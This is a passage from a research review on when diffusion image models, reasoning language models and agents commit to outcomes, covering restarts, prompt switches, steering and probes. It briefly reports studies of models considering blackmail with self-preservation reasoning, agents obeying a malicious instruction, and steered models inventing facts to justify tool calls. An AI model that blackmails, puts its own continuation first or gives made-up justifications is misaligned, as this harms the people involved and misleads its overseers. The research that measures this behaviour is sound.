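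Khilar returned to the population measure for a more detailed comparison. Using the same scale for both sides meant that the choice of scale no longer favoured one of them. The splits during generation should then match those in real images with noise added. The main model, NVIDIA's EDM, failed this test at first. The lopsidedness $h$ of its splits correlated at only 0.11 with that of the splits in the real images.

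Most of the error arose because EDM generated too many horses and automobiles and too few birds and deer. When Khilar reweighted the real images to match these proportions, the correlation rose to 0.97, compared with 0.98 between two halves of the real data. The timing errors also became no more variable than the differences between those halves. The model's classes still split at noise levels about 11% higher, and so slightly early.

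The agreement on $h$ is weaker evidence than it looks. When Khilar reweighted the real images to favor typical examples of each class, $h$ hardly changed until the reweighting was strong. The timing of the splits was much more sensitive, so the good match in timing is better evidence that class proportions were the main problem.

Khilar also corrected the proportions during generation. At every step, a classifier estimated the probability of each class, and the sampler moved the picture slightly towards classes that EDM drew too rarely. One round removed about half of the imbalance, so Khilar ran a second with the target moved further by the amount the first had missed. The correlation for $h$ then rose from about 0 to 0.89, the model's splits occurred at noise levels within about 2% of those for real images on average, and image quality stayed the same. This is direct evidence that the wrong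 proportions caused most of the error. The correction was incomplete, though. The imbalance measured by the guiding classifier fell from 0.134 to 0.051, close to the 0.048 expected by chance, but an independent classifier still measured 0.074.

Frogs made up 19% of the images from an older model, DDPM, while dogs and ships made up about 6% each. Matching the proportions again explained the lopsidedness, but DDPM's classes still split at only 80% of the noise level at which the real images' classes split (95% interval 66% to 93%), so by this measure it commits about 20% late. Khilar did not restart DDPM's images, so this finding is about its population of images, and it came from running the model with EDM's sampler instead of its own.

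All these experiments used a stochastic sampler, which adds fresh noise. A deterministic sampler would make every committor 0 or 1 from the first step, and it also links the noise levels differently. In a toy problem with an exact model, the stochastic sampler reproduced the timing in the data, while the deterministic one was off by a factor of 1.36.

### Restarting at every token

Text has the advantage that the possible next tokens and their probabilities are known. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, used this to study GPT-3.5. They generated one response by always taking the most probable token, then went back to each position. For every alternative token with a probability of at least 5%, they sampled 30 continuations and recorded the final answers. The overall distribution of answers at position $t$ is

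$$o_t = \sum_w p(w \mid \text{text so far})\; o_{t,w},$$

where $o_{t,w}$ is the distribution of answers after token $w$.

In one response, the model had to identify an actress born on 19 June 1972. Robin Tunney, the correct answer, was the most common final answer until token 34, where the model wrote "Mia". Almost every continuation from there ended with Mia Sara, who was born in a different year. The token that decides the answer can also look trivial. In a problem about electricity use, continuations most often reached $3,528 after an opening bracket and $504 after the word "by".

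To find such changes automatically, Bigelow and colleagues measured how far each distribution was from the one at the start. They then fitted straight lines to these distances and tested whether the fit needed at least one break. But reducing a distribution to a single distance can hide a fork. If two answers start at 50% each, a later change from 90:10 to 10:90 leaves the distance the same.

The analysis covered about 30 questions for most tasks. The last column gives the average chance that the model writes a whole response without sampling a token that would greatly shift the distribution of answers.

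| Task | Responses with a detected break | Chance of avoiding a major shift |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking coin flips | 0% | 20% |
| Joining the last letters of names | 63% | 30% |
| Maths, multiple choice (AQuA) | 30% | 33% |
| Maths, free answers (GSM8K) | 27% | 18% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 43% | 13% |
| Questions needing several facts (HotpotQA) | 32% | 26% |
| Writing a story to a given ending | 7% | 27% |

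The two measures differed widely on the coin-flip task. No response had a detected break, but small chances of sampling a disruptive token added up over the whole text. Such a token changes the odds of the possible answers but may not change the answer itself, so a 20% chance of avoiding one doesn't mean that 80% of responses would end differently.

Most responses without a detected break favoured one answer confidently from start to finish. In three tasks, many of the breaks came near the end. These late breaks may only mark where the model wrote its answer.

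With only 30 continuations, sampling error alone can make a smooth curve look jagged. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) took 200 samples per branch for 100 exam questions, and 1,000 for two of them. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct at every token and a small reasoning model at every sentence. The disagreement between independent sets of $n$ samples fell almost exactly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, as expected from pure sampling noise. With more samples, the curves became smooth except at a few forks. This is stronger evidence than the 2024 study for sudden changes within single responses, although it covers only multiple-choice questions and two 8-billion-parameter models.

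Averaging over neighbouring positions in the smooth stretches reduces the number of samples needed. Averaging across a fork would blur it, so Bigelow and colleagues first look for forks and then average only between them. With 30 samples at every fourth token, this was as accurate overall as using 3.3 times as many samples without smoothing. It didn't help near large forks, and at the largest it was slightly less accurate than the raw counts. Restarting at every sixteenth token instead of every fourth raised the error near forks from 0.07 to 0.16 and effectively missed them.

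### Restarting at every sentence

Bogdan and colleagues restarted whole sentences. They chose ten maths problems that DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B solved 25% to 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. From the start of every sentence, they sampled 100 continuations. They measured a sentence's importance as

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{answer} \mid \text{sentence replaced}) \,\big\|\, p(\text{answer} \mid \text{sentence kept})\,\big],$$

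counting only replacements with a different meaning. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when the two distributions are equal. If the model is right 40% of the time with a replacement and 80% of the time with the original, it is about 0.38.

On average, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt mattered more than those that did calculations. Calculations mattered most when importance was measured by forced answering instead. Both results make sense, because the forced answer changes once the model calculates a new number, but an earlier plan may already have made that calculation almost inevitable. The averages cover only 20 traces, from problems chosen because their outcome was uncertain at the start.

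A replacement can also have little effect because the model soon returns to the original idea. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept only continuations in which the idea never reappeared. They studied four models, with 20 traces each, in a scenario where the model can blackmail someone. The simpler measure had shown little difference between types of sentence. Under the new measure, plans had a clearer effect, while statements about self-preservation had almost none (0.001 to 0.003). But keeping only continuations that never return to the idea could favour runs that were already heading elsewhere, much as Khilar's first rule favoured images heading towards a pair.

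Macar and colleagues also found gradual changes within single traces. They gave a model exam questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and chose 40 traces that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied the opening sentences of each trace into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 continuations from each point. As they copied more sentences, the hinted answer usually became more common gradually, with no single decisive sentence. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) also reports a gradual, uneven process, on average, when agents decide whether to obey a malicious instruction.

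### How much do single traces differ?

Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, used restarts to study sixteen language models on four sets of maths and science questions. They sampled 16 continuations after every 16 tokens of each trace. They count a trace as committed from the first tested point where one answer has an estimated probability of at least 80% and stays at or above that level until the end. They report the position of this point as a fraction of the trace's length.

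Its standard deviation was 0.32 within a given model and task, compared with 0.16 between models and 0.07 between tasks. About 64% of the total variance was between traces from the same model and task, so averaging by model and task would hide it. Each question had only one sampled trace, so this variation includes differences in question difficulty as well as differences between runs.

Sampling error also makes commitment look later than it was. If an answer's true probability is 90%, fewer than 13 of 16 continuations will give it about 7% of the time, which puts the estimate below the threshold. Over ten tested points, the chance of at least one such dip is about 50%. The rule requires every later estimate to stay high, so a trace that settled early can appear to settle late.

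Keeping the full distribution of answers also shows changes that a measure of uncertainty would not show. In one trace, the model first favoured 12 and later 18. If the probabilities changed from 80% for 12 and 20% for 18 to 20% for 12 and 80% for 18, the uncertainty would stay the same.

### The effect of temperature

The committor of a piece of text depends on how the program samples tokens. Temperature, $T$, controls how strongly the program favours high-scoring tokens:

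$$p_w \propto e^{z_w/T},$$

where $z_w$ is the score of token $w$. In one physics answer, GPT-3.5 gave "9" a probability of 54% and "8" a probability of 29%, and the choice largely determined the final answer. At the temperature that gave these probabilities, "9" is 1.9 times as likely as "8". Halving the temperature squares that ratio, to about 3.5. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding, and every restart gives the same answer.

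Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues found that a higher temperature delayed commitment on average. Published commitment times are therefore hard to compare, because their study used a temperature of 0.7, Bogdan and colleagues used 0.6, and *Forking Fast* used 1.0. Both Forking Paths studies also generated the original response without randomness and then sampled the continuations, so they measured the committor along a path that an ordinary sampled run might not follow.

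Many experiments also discard the least likely tokens, which can hide rare outcomes completely. Even when every token is kept, an outcome with a committor of 1% has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 restarts.

### Finding places to restart

The 2024 Forking Paths analysis needed about a million tokens, or $2, for each response. Restarting 100 times at every sentence of an average trace in *Thought Anchors* takes more than 14,000 continuations. Restarting only where a fork seems likely takes fewer, for example where the model suddenly becomes less certain of the next token. In *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), restarting maths solutions at the largest jumps in uncertainty produced a 1.36 times higher share of distinct answers than restarting at the smallest jumps.

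The difference is modest, and *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) suggests one reason for it. A model can be very uncertain about which of two equivalent expressions to write, such as "company" or "company's", even when the choice doesn't affect the answer. Uncertainty about the next token can suggest which points to test, but only restarting from those points shows whether the outcome depends on the token chosen.

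## Changing the computation at one chosen step

Restarting can't show when a decision is made in the many image generators whose samplers add no fresh noise. Researchers can still change something, such as the prompt, at a chosen step and compare the finished picture with the original. If a change at step 2 alters the outcome and the same change at step 20 doesn't, something became fixed between those steps. Scalena and colleagues did a similar test on text by corrupting numbers before and after their commitment boundary.

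Restarts measure where a run tends to go when nobody interferes, while an intervention tests whether one particular change alters the outcome. A picture could have a 99% chance of becoming a horse if left alone and still become a truck if someone changes the prompt.

### Switching the prompt partway through

In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) start generating an image with a neutral prompt, such as "a realistic photo of a person", and switch at a chosen step to "a realistic photo of an old person". They then use a vision-language model to check whether the person in the finished image is old. They repeat this for every step and for 100 different starting noises, called seeds. The concept insertion success at a step is the share of seeds that pass this check when the prompt is switched at that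 step.

In tests of about 800 descriptions across five image generators, style, weather, season and time of day had to be added early. Age and gender could usually be added as late as the middle of the run, and accessories even later. In SDXL, adding an accessory 59% of the way through the run still worked for half of the seeds. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, which learn straighter paths from noise to image, adding new concepts generally stopped working earlier than in the other models.

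The timing also depended on the rest of the picture. Switching the prompt could add a baby to a playground at a later step than to a bus stop, and adding a horse to a living room required an earlier switch than adding a cat. So a failed switch to a horse prompt shows that what was already in that picture kept the prompt from adding a horse, rather than when the model decides on horses in general.

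Switching the other way, from a prompt with the concept to the neutral one, tended to stop working much earlier in the run. Sammani and colleagues suggest that starting with the concept primes the model towards it. Another likely reason is that the neutral prompt doesn't rule out the concept, since "a person" can also describe an old person. The same concept can therefore seem to lock at different times in the same model, depending on whether the experimenter tries to add or remove it.

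Early switches also change more than the intended concept. In an editing test, the similarity between the original and edited images was 0.93 when the switch came late enough that 30% of insertions worked, and 0.77 when it came early enough that 90% worked. Some early insertions may therefore succeed because the model draws a largely different picture.

### What the average over seeds hides

With a sampler that adds no noise, each seed gives only a yes or a no at each switching step. If the new concept can enter each picture up to some last step and not after it, the averaged curve is a mean of abrupt drops from yes to no, like the one in the earlier table of four runs. Its slope then reflects how much that last step varies between pictures.

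Sammani and colleagues use the distance between the 70% and 50% points to describe how sharply a concept locks. For accessories in SDXL, that distance is 0.12 of the run, or about five of its 40 steps. If each picture switches once, a fifth of the pictures lock during those five steps. The steeper curves of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev could therefore mean that their pictures lock at more similar times rather than that any one picture locks more suddenly. The average can also hide reversals, such as a picture in which adding a concept works at step 10, fails at step 12 and works again at step 14.

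The seeds were not a random sample either. Sammani and colleagues discarded those that produced the concept under the neutral prompt, because a switch could add nothing there. If too few seeds remained, they also steered the first part of the run away from the concept. Discarding seeds makes the effect of the switch easier to isolate, but it removes the runs most likely to produce the concept. The remaining pictures are probably harder to change than average, which would make the concept seem to lock earlier than it does.

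### Suppressing a cat at different steps

A new prompt changes all of the model's text input. *DifFRACT* describes a narrower intervention in FLUX.1[schnell], which makes an image in four steps and processes text and image information in separate streams. Circuit tracing starts from one transcoder feature, such as one that responds to a cat's eyes, and calculates how much each earlier feature or input contributed to it at a given step.

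The experimenters traced 20 image features at every step. On average, the text stream supplied 90% of the traced influence at the first step and 5% at the last. This suggested that changing text features would work only early in the run.

To test this, they multiplied the activations of the text features for "cat" by −30, which reverses the features' effect instead of switching them off. They did this either at steps 0 and 1 or at steps 2 and 3, for 12 prompts with three seeds each. Annotators who did not know the condition then compared the images with the originals. The cat had disappeared from 26 of 36 images (72.2%) after early suppression and from none of the 36 after late suppression.

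With only 36 attempts, the true success rate of late suppression could still be as high as 8%, but the difference between early and late suppression is large. This is good evidence that the text features had finished influencing the image by step 2. It is weaker evidence that the cat itself was fixed, since late suppression may have failed only because the text had little influence left on the image. Suppressing the image stream's own cat features at steps 2 and 3 would test more directly whether the cat could still be removed.

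### Guidance in the middle of the run

Some earlier experiments varied how strongly the prompt acts at each step. Most image generators use guidance, which means that they make one guess with the prompt $c$ and one without it, then exaggerate the difference:

$$D_{\text{guided}} = w\,D(x \mid c) + (1-w)\,D(x).$$

Here $D$ is the network's guess at the clean image. With $w = 1$ there is no guidance, and a larger $w$ pushes the picture harder towards the prompt. *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* (Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) found that guidance at high noise drew pictures towards a few templates per prompt, while guidance at low noise was largely unnecessary. Applying guidance at only 6 of 32 steps, in the middle of the run, improved the best FID on ImageNet-512 from 1.81 to 1.40 (lower is better).

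*Analysis of Classifier-Free Guidance Weight Schedulers* (2024) also found that removing guidance from an early part of the run improved FID, but in that study removing it from a later part made FID significantly worse. An example in *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) shows that early guidance can have a lasting effect. When guidance was strong throughout, an ambiguous dark patch started turning into a fifth cup early on, and the cup stayed in the final picture. With weaker early guidance, the patch faded, leaving four cups.

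However, the edges of the useful interval don't necessarily mark decisions. *Guidance Breaks the Fitted Operator* (2026) derives the low-noise edge from the sampler's step size, which on some schedules becomes too large for strong guidance to work reliably. This argument doesn't explain the high-noise edge.

### Replacing only the first step

Distillation trains a fast image model to do in about four steps what a slower base model does in dozens. The fast model's images are often good but too similar to one another. In *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, Gandikota and Bau (2025) traced this problem to the first step. For each of five prompts, they generated 100 images from different starting noises and measured the average perceptual distance between pairs.

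| Who runs the steps | Average distance between images |
|---|---|
| Base model throughout | 0.337 |
| Distilled model throughout | 0.264 |
| Base model for the first step, distilled model for the rest | 0.350 |

They also tried the reverse, with the distilled model running the first step and the base model the later ones, and Gandikota and Bau report that this did not help. The two swaps are more informative together than either would be alone. If the sampler adds no noise, we can write the whole run as

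$$F(z) = H(R(z)),$$

where $z$ is the starting noise, $R$ is the first step and $H$ is everything after it. When $R$ sends different noises to nearly the same state, $H$ has little variety left to work with. The first swap shows that the distilled model's $H$ can preserve variety, and the reverse swap shows that a better $H$ doesn't bring it back.

In *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with a four-step version of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. They replaced its first step with the base model's steps over the same range of noise. Diversity, measured on a different scale, rose from 0.214 to 0.312 and increased for 98 of 100 prompts. Replacing more steps added little, since replacing the first alone gave 91% of the gain.

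Guidance could explain some of the improvement, but it probably isn't the main explanation. Gandikota and Bau got the most diversity when the base model used almost no guidance in the first step, and guidance at high noise is known to reduce variety. However, Tang and colleagues also trained a small correction that acts only in the distilled model's first step and makes it imitate the base model. Raising the base model's guidance weight from 1 to 10 reduced the resulting diversity only from 0.313 to 0.287, still far above the original 0.214.

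These experiments show where differences between pictures disappear, not when a model commits to any single picture. In a four-step run, the first step is already 25% of the total, and Gandikota and Bau found that the base model needed about 30% of its steps to develop as much structure as the distilled models had after one. The claim that distilled models commit almost immediately therefore depends partly on counting steps instead of measuring how much noise each step removes.

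### Steering a decision before the reasoning

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) asked whether reasoning models choose an action before they start to reason about it. The choice was whether to call a tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. They trained linear probes on two small models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, using two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. Just before the reasoning began, the probes predicted the eventual choice with an AUC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. The AUC was lower when the models were about 5% of the way through their reasoning, but was close to 1 again by the end.

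The early result is less surprising than it sounds, because the prompt already contains the request and the list of tools. A probe could detect that none of the tools fits the request even if the model has not yet chosen what to do. To find out whether the signal affects behaviour, Esakkiraja and colleagues used activation steering. They took the mean activation just before the reasoning in runs that ended in a tool call, subtracted the mean for the other runs to get a vector $v$, and added a multiple of it to the model's state:

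$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards a tool call, and a negative one pushes it away. The table gives the share of 100 held-out decisions that changed at the strongest setting.

| Model and benchmark | Tool call prevented | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

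The control was a vector from an unrelated true-or-false task with activations of similar size. Adding it changed no decisions in any model or benchmark. This rules out the simplest objection, that any disturbance of that size would change the decision.

The written reasoning often changed to fit the new decision. For example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool could set the volume. The model normally replied that it could not play music. Under steering, its reasoning still included this problem, but it set the volume to 100. Two other language models compared the steered and original replies and sorted the differences into six categories. They agreed on the category for 58 of the tool calls that steering induced in Qwen3-4B on When2Call. In 53 of these, the reply mainly used invented facts or user intentions to justify the call. In the other 5, it acknowledged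 a constraint and then dismissed it.

Steering Qwen3-4B away from tool calls usually made it hesitate longer. Even the When2Call runs in which it still made the tool call grew from 208 to 477 tokens on average.

These results show that the direction $v$ influences the choice, but not that the choice was fixed before the reasoning. Esakkiraja and colleagues computed $v$ from activations before the reasoning, but they added it while the model read the prompt and at every token it wrote, so the intervention continued throughout the reasoning. Qwen3-4B was also easier to steer when it reasoned. On When2Call, steering induced tool calls in 62% of cases with reasoning and 29% without. The effect may build up over hundreds of tokens, or reasoning may amplify a small early push. Adding $v$ only before the reasoning in some runs, and only during it in others, would help separate these explanations.

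### When a change has no effect

An intervention can fail because it is too weak. Given the prompt "a bat", FLUX.1[schnell] normally draws the animal. *DifFRACT* amplified five text features related to baseball. At 30 times their normal strength, 33% of the images showed the baseball meaning, and at 100 times, 70% did. Someone who had tried only the weaker setting might have concluded that the meaning was mostly fixed. The cat experiment used only one strength, so a stronger push at steps 2 and 3 might have had some effect.

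An intervention can also fail because it targets the wrong part of the model. The same researchers tried to turn dogs into cats in generated images. Suppressing the dog features removed the dog from 29 of 36 images but produced a cat in only one. Reversing a feature that seemed to keep cats out of the image when the prompt mentioned a dog produced no cats. Doing both together, at lower strengths, turned the dog into a cat in 13 of 36 images. The first two results alone would have wrongly suggested that the model could hardly draw a cat from those prompts. GLM-Z1-9B may be a similar case. On When2Call, tripling the steering strength left the share of prevented tool calls at about 10%, so the problem was probably the steering direction or the layer rather than the strength.

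A third possibility is that the influence is spread over many steps. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that switching guidance on or off at one step at a time consistently underestimated its harm, and they suggest that the harm builds up over consecutive steps. Suppose a picture changes class only if it moves by at least 5 units, and guidance moves it by 1 unit at each of ten steps. Removing guidance from any one step leaves 9 units, so every single-step test would find no effect on the class, although guidance as a whole determined it.

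### When a change goes too far

A successful intervention can push the model into a state that it would never reach by itself. FLUX.1[schnell] tends to draw stop signs and strawberries red even when the prompt specifies another colour. *DifFRACT* tested a correction that multiplied four features by −80, with three of the four chosen in different ways. One choice removed the red from nearly every image but destroyed the object in 76% of them. Choosing the features by circuit tracing worked much better, giving the requested colour in 82% of images, but it still destroyed the object in 14%, including all 30 blue strawberries. A test that checked only for the absence of red would have counted many ruined images as successes.

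Swapping models is a milder intervention, but it can also create new behaviour. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, the combined model's diversity was 0.312, higher than the base model's 0.269. The distilled model's later steps started from states that its own first step would not normally produce, so the swap did more than restore what distillation had removed.

There is also no neutral way to make "the same change" at two different steps. In the two-point example from the theory section, a run at $x = 1$ ends at +1 with probability $\text{sigmoid}(2x/\sigma^2)$. We can push the run towards −1 by a fixed distance of 1 or by one standard deviation of the current noise.

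| Noise level $\sigma$ | Chance of +1 before the push | After a push of 1 | After a push of $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | above 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

The fixed push makes the odds even at every noise level, so its effect is largest at the end and the outcome never seems settled. The push that shrinks with the noise has almost no effect by $\sigma = 0.5$, so the same outcome seems settled by then. At $\sigma = 0.2$ the fixed push would still make the odds even, but it would do so by moving the run to $x = 0$, where the density of ordinary runs is less than a hundred-thousandth of its peak. This would not be evidence that the run was still undecided before the push.

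## Following agents through whole episodes

Restarts and interventions both require a researcher to return a run to an earlier state. For an image or a reasoning trace, saving the noisy picture or the text so far is enough. An agent's episode also depends on its environment, so two restarts from the same step can end differently because the model chose differently or because a website returned a different page. The environment also keeps the effects of earlier actions. If an agent emails the wrong person, it can reconsider its plan, and a researcher can delete the mistake from its context, but the recipient still has the email.

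Observations strongly influence what an agent does next. In *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) recorded a coding agent as it searched for the files behind a reported software problem. Of the targets the agent opened for the first time, 69% had already appeared in earlier tool output. Predictions based on the latest output alone included the right target in their top three guesses 33% of the time, compared with 6% for predictions based on dependencies between files. A step may therefore look decisive only because an important observation arrived just before it.

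### A web agent without a baseline

Aghzal and colleagues tried to trace such influences in their browsing agent, which tried to use nonexistent page elements in about a third of its 2,071 actions. Activation patching needs two inputs that differ in one controlled way, but two steps on the web usually differ in page, task and history at once. To create matched pairs, the team deleted the agent's chosen action from the list of available ones. The deletion led to an invalid action in only 38% of cases, and the two episodes were no longer comparable after a single step.

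Information from earlier steps also complicated the test. Corrupting the list of available actions with noise changed the agent's choice only if that list was its sole source. In half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same element before and could recover it from its action history. A test that corrupted only the current page's list would wrongly make these choices appear independent of anything the agent had read.

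This makes it hard to interpret the probe that predicted invalid actions before the agent had written anything. The probe may have detected a plan from earlier steps, or only a page that lacked the search box such agents usually look for. Steering along a probe's direction corrected 85% of the invalid actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones, which is good evidence that the direction influences the action. But that direction came from a later point, when the agent was about to name the page element, so the result doesn't show that the choice was fixed before the output began. Much of the effect also disappeared when the researchers reformatted the action list. Aghzal and colleagues suggest that an agent may commit gradually over several steps, though they did not test this.

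### Comparing repeated runs at the same step

One way round the missing baseline is to run the same task many times and compare the runs with one another. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, gave Llama-3.1-70B 100 HotpotQA questions and tools for finding evidence. They ran each question ten times. At each step $s$, they took the internal state $h_i$ of every run $i$ at the last token the model had written, and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of runs:

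$$\text{Sim}(s) = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos\big(h_i^{(s)}, h_j^{(s)}\big).$$

They call convergence between these states representational commitment. They measured how stable the agent's behaviour was by dividing the standard deviation of episode lengths by the mean length. Behaviour counts as stable if the episodes take 12 and 13 steps, but not if they take 5 and 25.

At step 4, halfway through the model's layers, questions with more similar states had less variable episodes ($r = -0.35$). At step 1 the correlation was +0.20, in the opposite direction. If similarity at the two steps had equal spread and was otherwise unrelated, its average would correlate with variability at only

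$$\frac{0.20 - 0.35}{\sqrt{2}} \approx -0.11,$$

which is too weak to detect with about 94 questions. The positive value is itself weak evidence, since it barely reached significance before any correction for the 55 combinations of step and layer that Mehta and Datta examined. The value at step 4 survived that correction. The safer conclusion is that the link was missing at the start and appeared around steps 3 and 4, so averaging over steps would still dilute it.

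The timing also varied with the model and the task. Mehta and Datta's strongest reported correlation came at step 5 for the smaller model Phi-3 (−0.58) and at step 3 for Llama on a set of yes-or-no questions (−0.83). Combining these experiments at a single step would obscure the difference in timing. Episodes that end early drop out of the analysis at later steps, as short reasoning traces do, and only 65 of the 100 questions still had enough running episodes at step 5.

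The similarity score is an average over pairs of runs, so it can hide a split between them. Suppose ten runs divide evenly between two plans, with a cosine of 1 within each group and 0.8 between the groups. The average over all 45 pairs is 0.89, the same as if every pair had a cosine of 0.89 and there were no clear choice between plans.

### Similar states, similar reading

The runs seem to have converged mainly because the agent had read the same things in each. Overlap in the text of the agent's observations predicted stable behaviour better than its internal states did ($r = -0.63$). Once Mehta and Datta controlled for this overlap, the partial correlation for the internal states was 0.09, indistinguishable from zero.

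They also compared runs that shared the same history up to step 3 and then received either an instruction to commit to a strategy, a neutral passage of the same length, or nothing.

| Added after step 3 | Similarity at step 4 | Variability of episode length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.922 | 0.112 | 92.3% |
| Neutral passage | 0.979 | 0.132 | 90.2% |
| Instruction to commit | 0.995 | 0.095 | 90.8% |

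The instruction made behaviour more stable than the neutral passage did, but its advantage over adding nothing was not significant after correction. The neutral passage made internal states more similar without making the episodes more stable. Shared wording can therefore make internal states look alike even if the runs do not share a plan.

Stable behaviour did not indicate a correct answer either. Similarity averaged 0.903 for questions the agent usually got right and 0.932 for questions where it usually gave the same wrong answer, a difference that was not significant. Similarity also didn't predict whether the ten runs would agree on an answer. It predicted stable episode lengths on easy questions ($r = -0.57$) but not on hard ones ($r = -0.02$).

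A monitor could still use several partial runs to decide where to add computation. With three runs per question, Mehta and Datta's predictor distinguished stable questions from variable ones with an average AUC of 0.81, rising to 0.97 with ten. The ten-run result compares only the most stable fifth of questions with the most variable fifth. On all questions, the same features scored 0.73 and the best alternative scored 0.85, so three runs would probably score below 0.81 on ordinary questions. A single live episode has no other runs to compare, so this method can't show when the agent commits to a decision.

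### Six changes of mind before one move

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed single decisions in a much simpler environment. The model gpt-oss-20b had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a maze drawn in text. At every step it saw the whole maze but none of its earlier moves, reasoned about what to do, and moved up, down, left or right. The design can therefore show how the model settles on a move but not how a plan forms over an episode.

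They forced a choice at up to 80 points in each reasoning trace, covering 1,276 decisions from 95 episodes. They counted a decision as committed from the first tested point after which the preferred move never changed. The median commitment came 49% of the way through the reasoning, after the preferred move had changed an average of six times. It came later in long traces (60% for the longest quarter of traces) than in short ones (32%). In 753 decisions, the model stated its final choice in the text. The forced preference had settled before that statement in all but one, by a median of 523 tokens.

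These changes of preference seldom came after the model corrected a mistake about its surroundings. Okcu and colleagues also asked the model about its surroundings partway through the reasoning, for example whether there was a wall to its left. Only 14 of the 682 changes in preferred move coincided with an answer becoming right or wrong. Average accuracy on these questions was 82.8% before commitment and 83.0% afterwards. In three cases where the agent walked into a wall, it correctly reported that the way was blocked.

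To measure this kind of mismatch, Okcu and colleagues used probes to estimate the probability $b(s)$ that the model assigned to each possible state $s$ of the maze. They inferred a value $g$ for each state from the model's own moves. The expected value of a move $a$, and the loss from taking it instead of the best move, are then

$$V(a) = \sum_s b(s)\,g(s_a), \qquad R = \max_{a'} V(a') - V(a),$$

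where $s_a$ is the state that move $a$ leads to from $s$. They call $R$ the belief-action gap. It is zero when the agent takes the move that its estimated beliefs and values favour.

Over a larger set of 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 for moves forced before any reasoning to 0.268 for moves made after it. The probes' accuracy in locating the agent's exact cell also fell, from 35% to 13%. The moves therefore became more consistent with the estimated beliefs even though those beliefs became less precise.

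But the estimates behind this result are rough. The inferred values predicted only 29% of held-out moves before reasoning and 45% after it, compared with 25% for guessing. The probes also used only three tokens each time. When they couldn't recover a position from the last three tokens of the reasoning, the model could still get it from the prompt.

### Gradual or sharp?

Okcu and colleagues describe commitment as gradual, while Scalena and colleagues found that confidence typically rose in one dominant jump. Both studied gpt-oss-20b with forced answers and found similar timing. Scalena and colleagues placed the commitment boundary for this model between 43% and 68% of the way through its traces.

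The main evidence for a gradual change is averaged over decisions. The mean probability of the eventual move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. Over the whole trace, the chance that the preferred move would change by the next tested point fell from 13.3% to 1.9%.

Abrupt commitments at different times could produce both curves. Suppose each decision has a 13.3% chance of changing between one tested point and the next until it commits, and no chance afterwards. The traces had 77 tested points on average, so a decision that committed 49% of the way through would change about five times first, close to the observed six. The average rate of change would fall smoothly as more decisions committed, even though no individual decision changed less often before committing. The averages are therefore consistent with abrupt commitment, but they don't establish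 that the decisions were made this way.

Another result suggests that at least some decisions settled more slowly. The probability of the eventual move rose above 0.8 and stayed there from a median of 65% of the way through the trace, while the median commitment came at 49%. If every decision had jumped straight from wavering to lasting confidence, these medians would be the same. Temporary drops in confidence after the preference had settled could also explain some of the delay.

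The studies also selected different runs. Scalena and colleagues kept only traces in which reasoning greatly increased confidence in the right answer. Okcu and colleagues kept every decision, and the eventual move already averaged a probability of 0.34 before any reasoning, which left less room for a large jump. The spacing of the tests probably matters less. Okcu and colleagues usually tested every 20 tokens, and their sentences averaged about 15 tokens, so both studies measured at roughly the same scale.

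The probabilities at each tested point of each decision could settle much of this disagreement, and Okcu and colleagues have already recorded them at 98,310 points. For each decision, they could calculate the ratio of the largest increase to the second largest, in log-odds as well as probability, and apply the same selection rules to both studies. Simulated decisions that drift without jumping would show what ratio to expect by chance. Aligning the decisions to their commitment points wouldn't be enough, because it can create an apparent jump in data that has none.

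Restarts would provide an independent check. Commitment would be sharp if the share of restarts ending in "up" typically rose from 40% to 95% between neighbouring points, and gradual if it passed through many values in between.

### Changing the reasoning and changing the activations

Okcu and colleagues then tested what determined the forced move. They combined the maze from one decision with part of the reasoning from another decision, where the model had chosen a different move. The model gave the move from the transplanted reasoning a probability of 60% to 67%, and the original move 13% to 17%.

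Adding one sentence claiming that the second-favourite move was correct always changed the forced move when the eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and still changed it 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. Adding a neutral sentence changed it 9.6% of the time.

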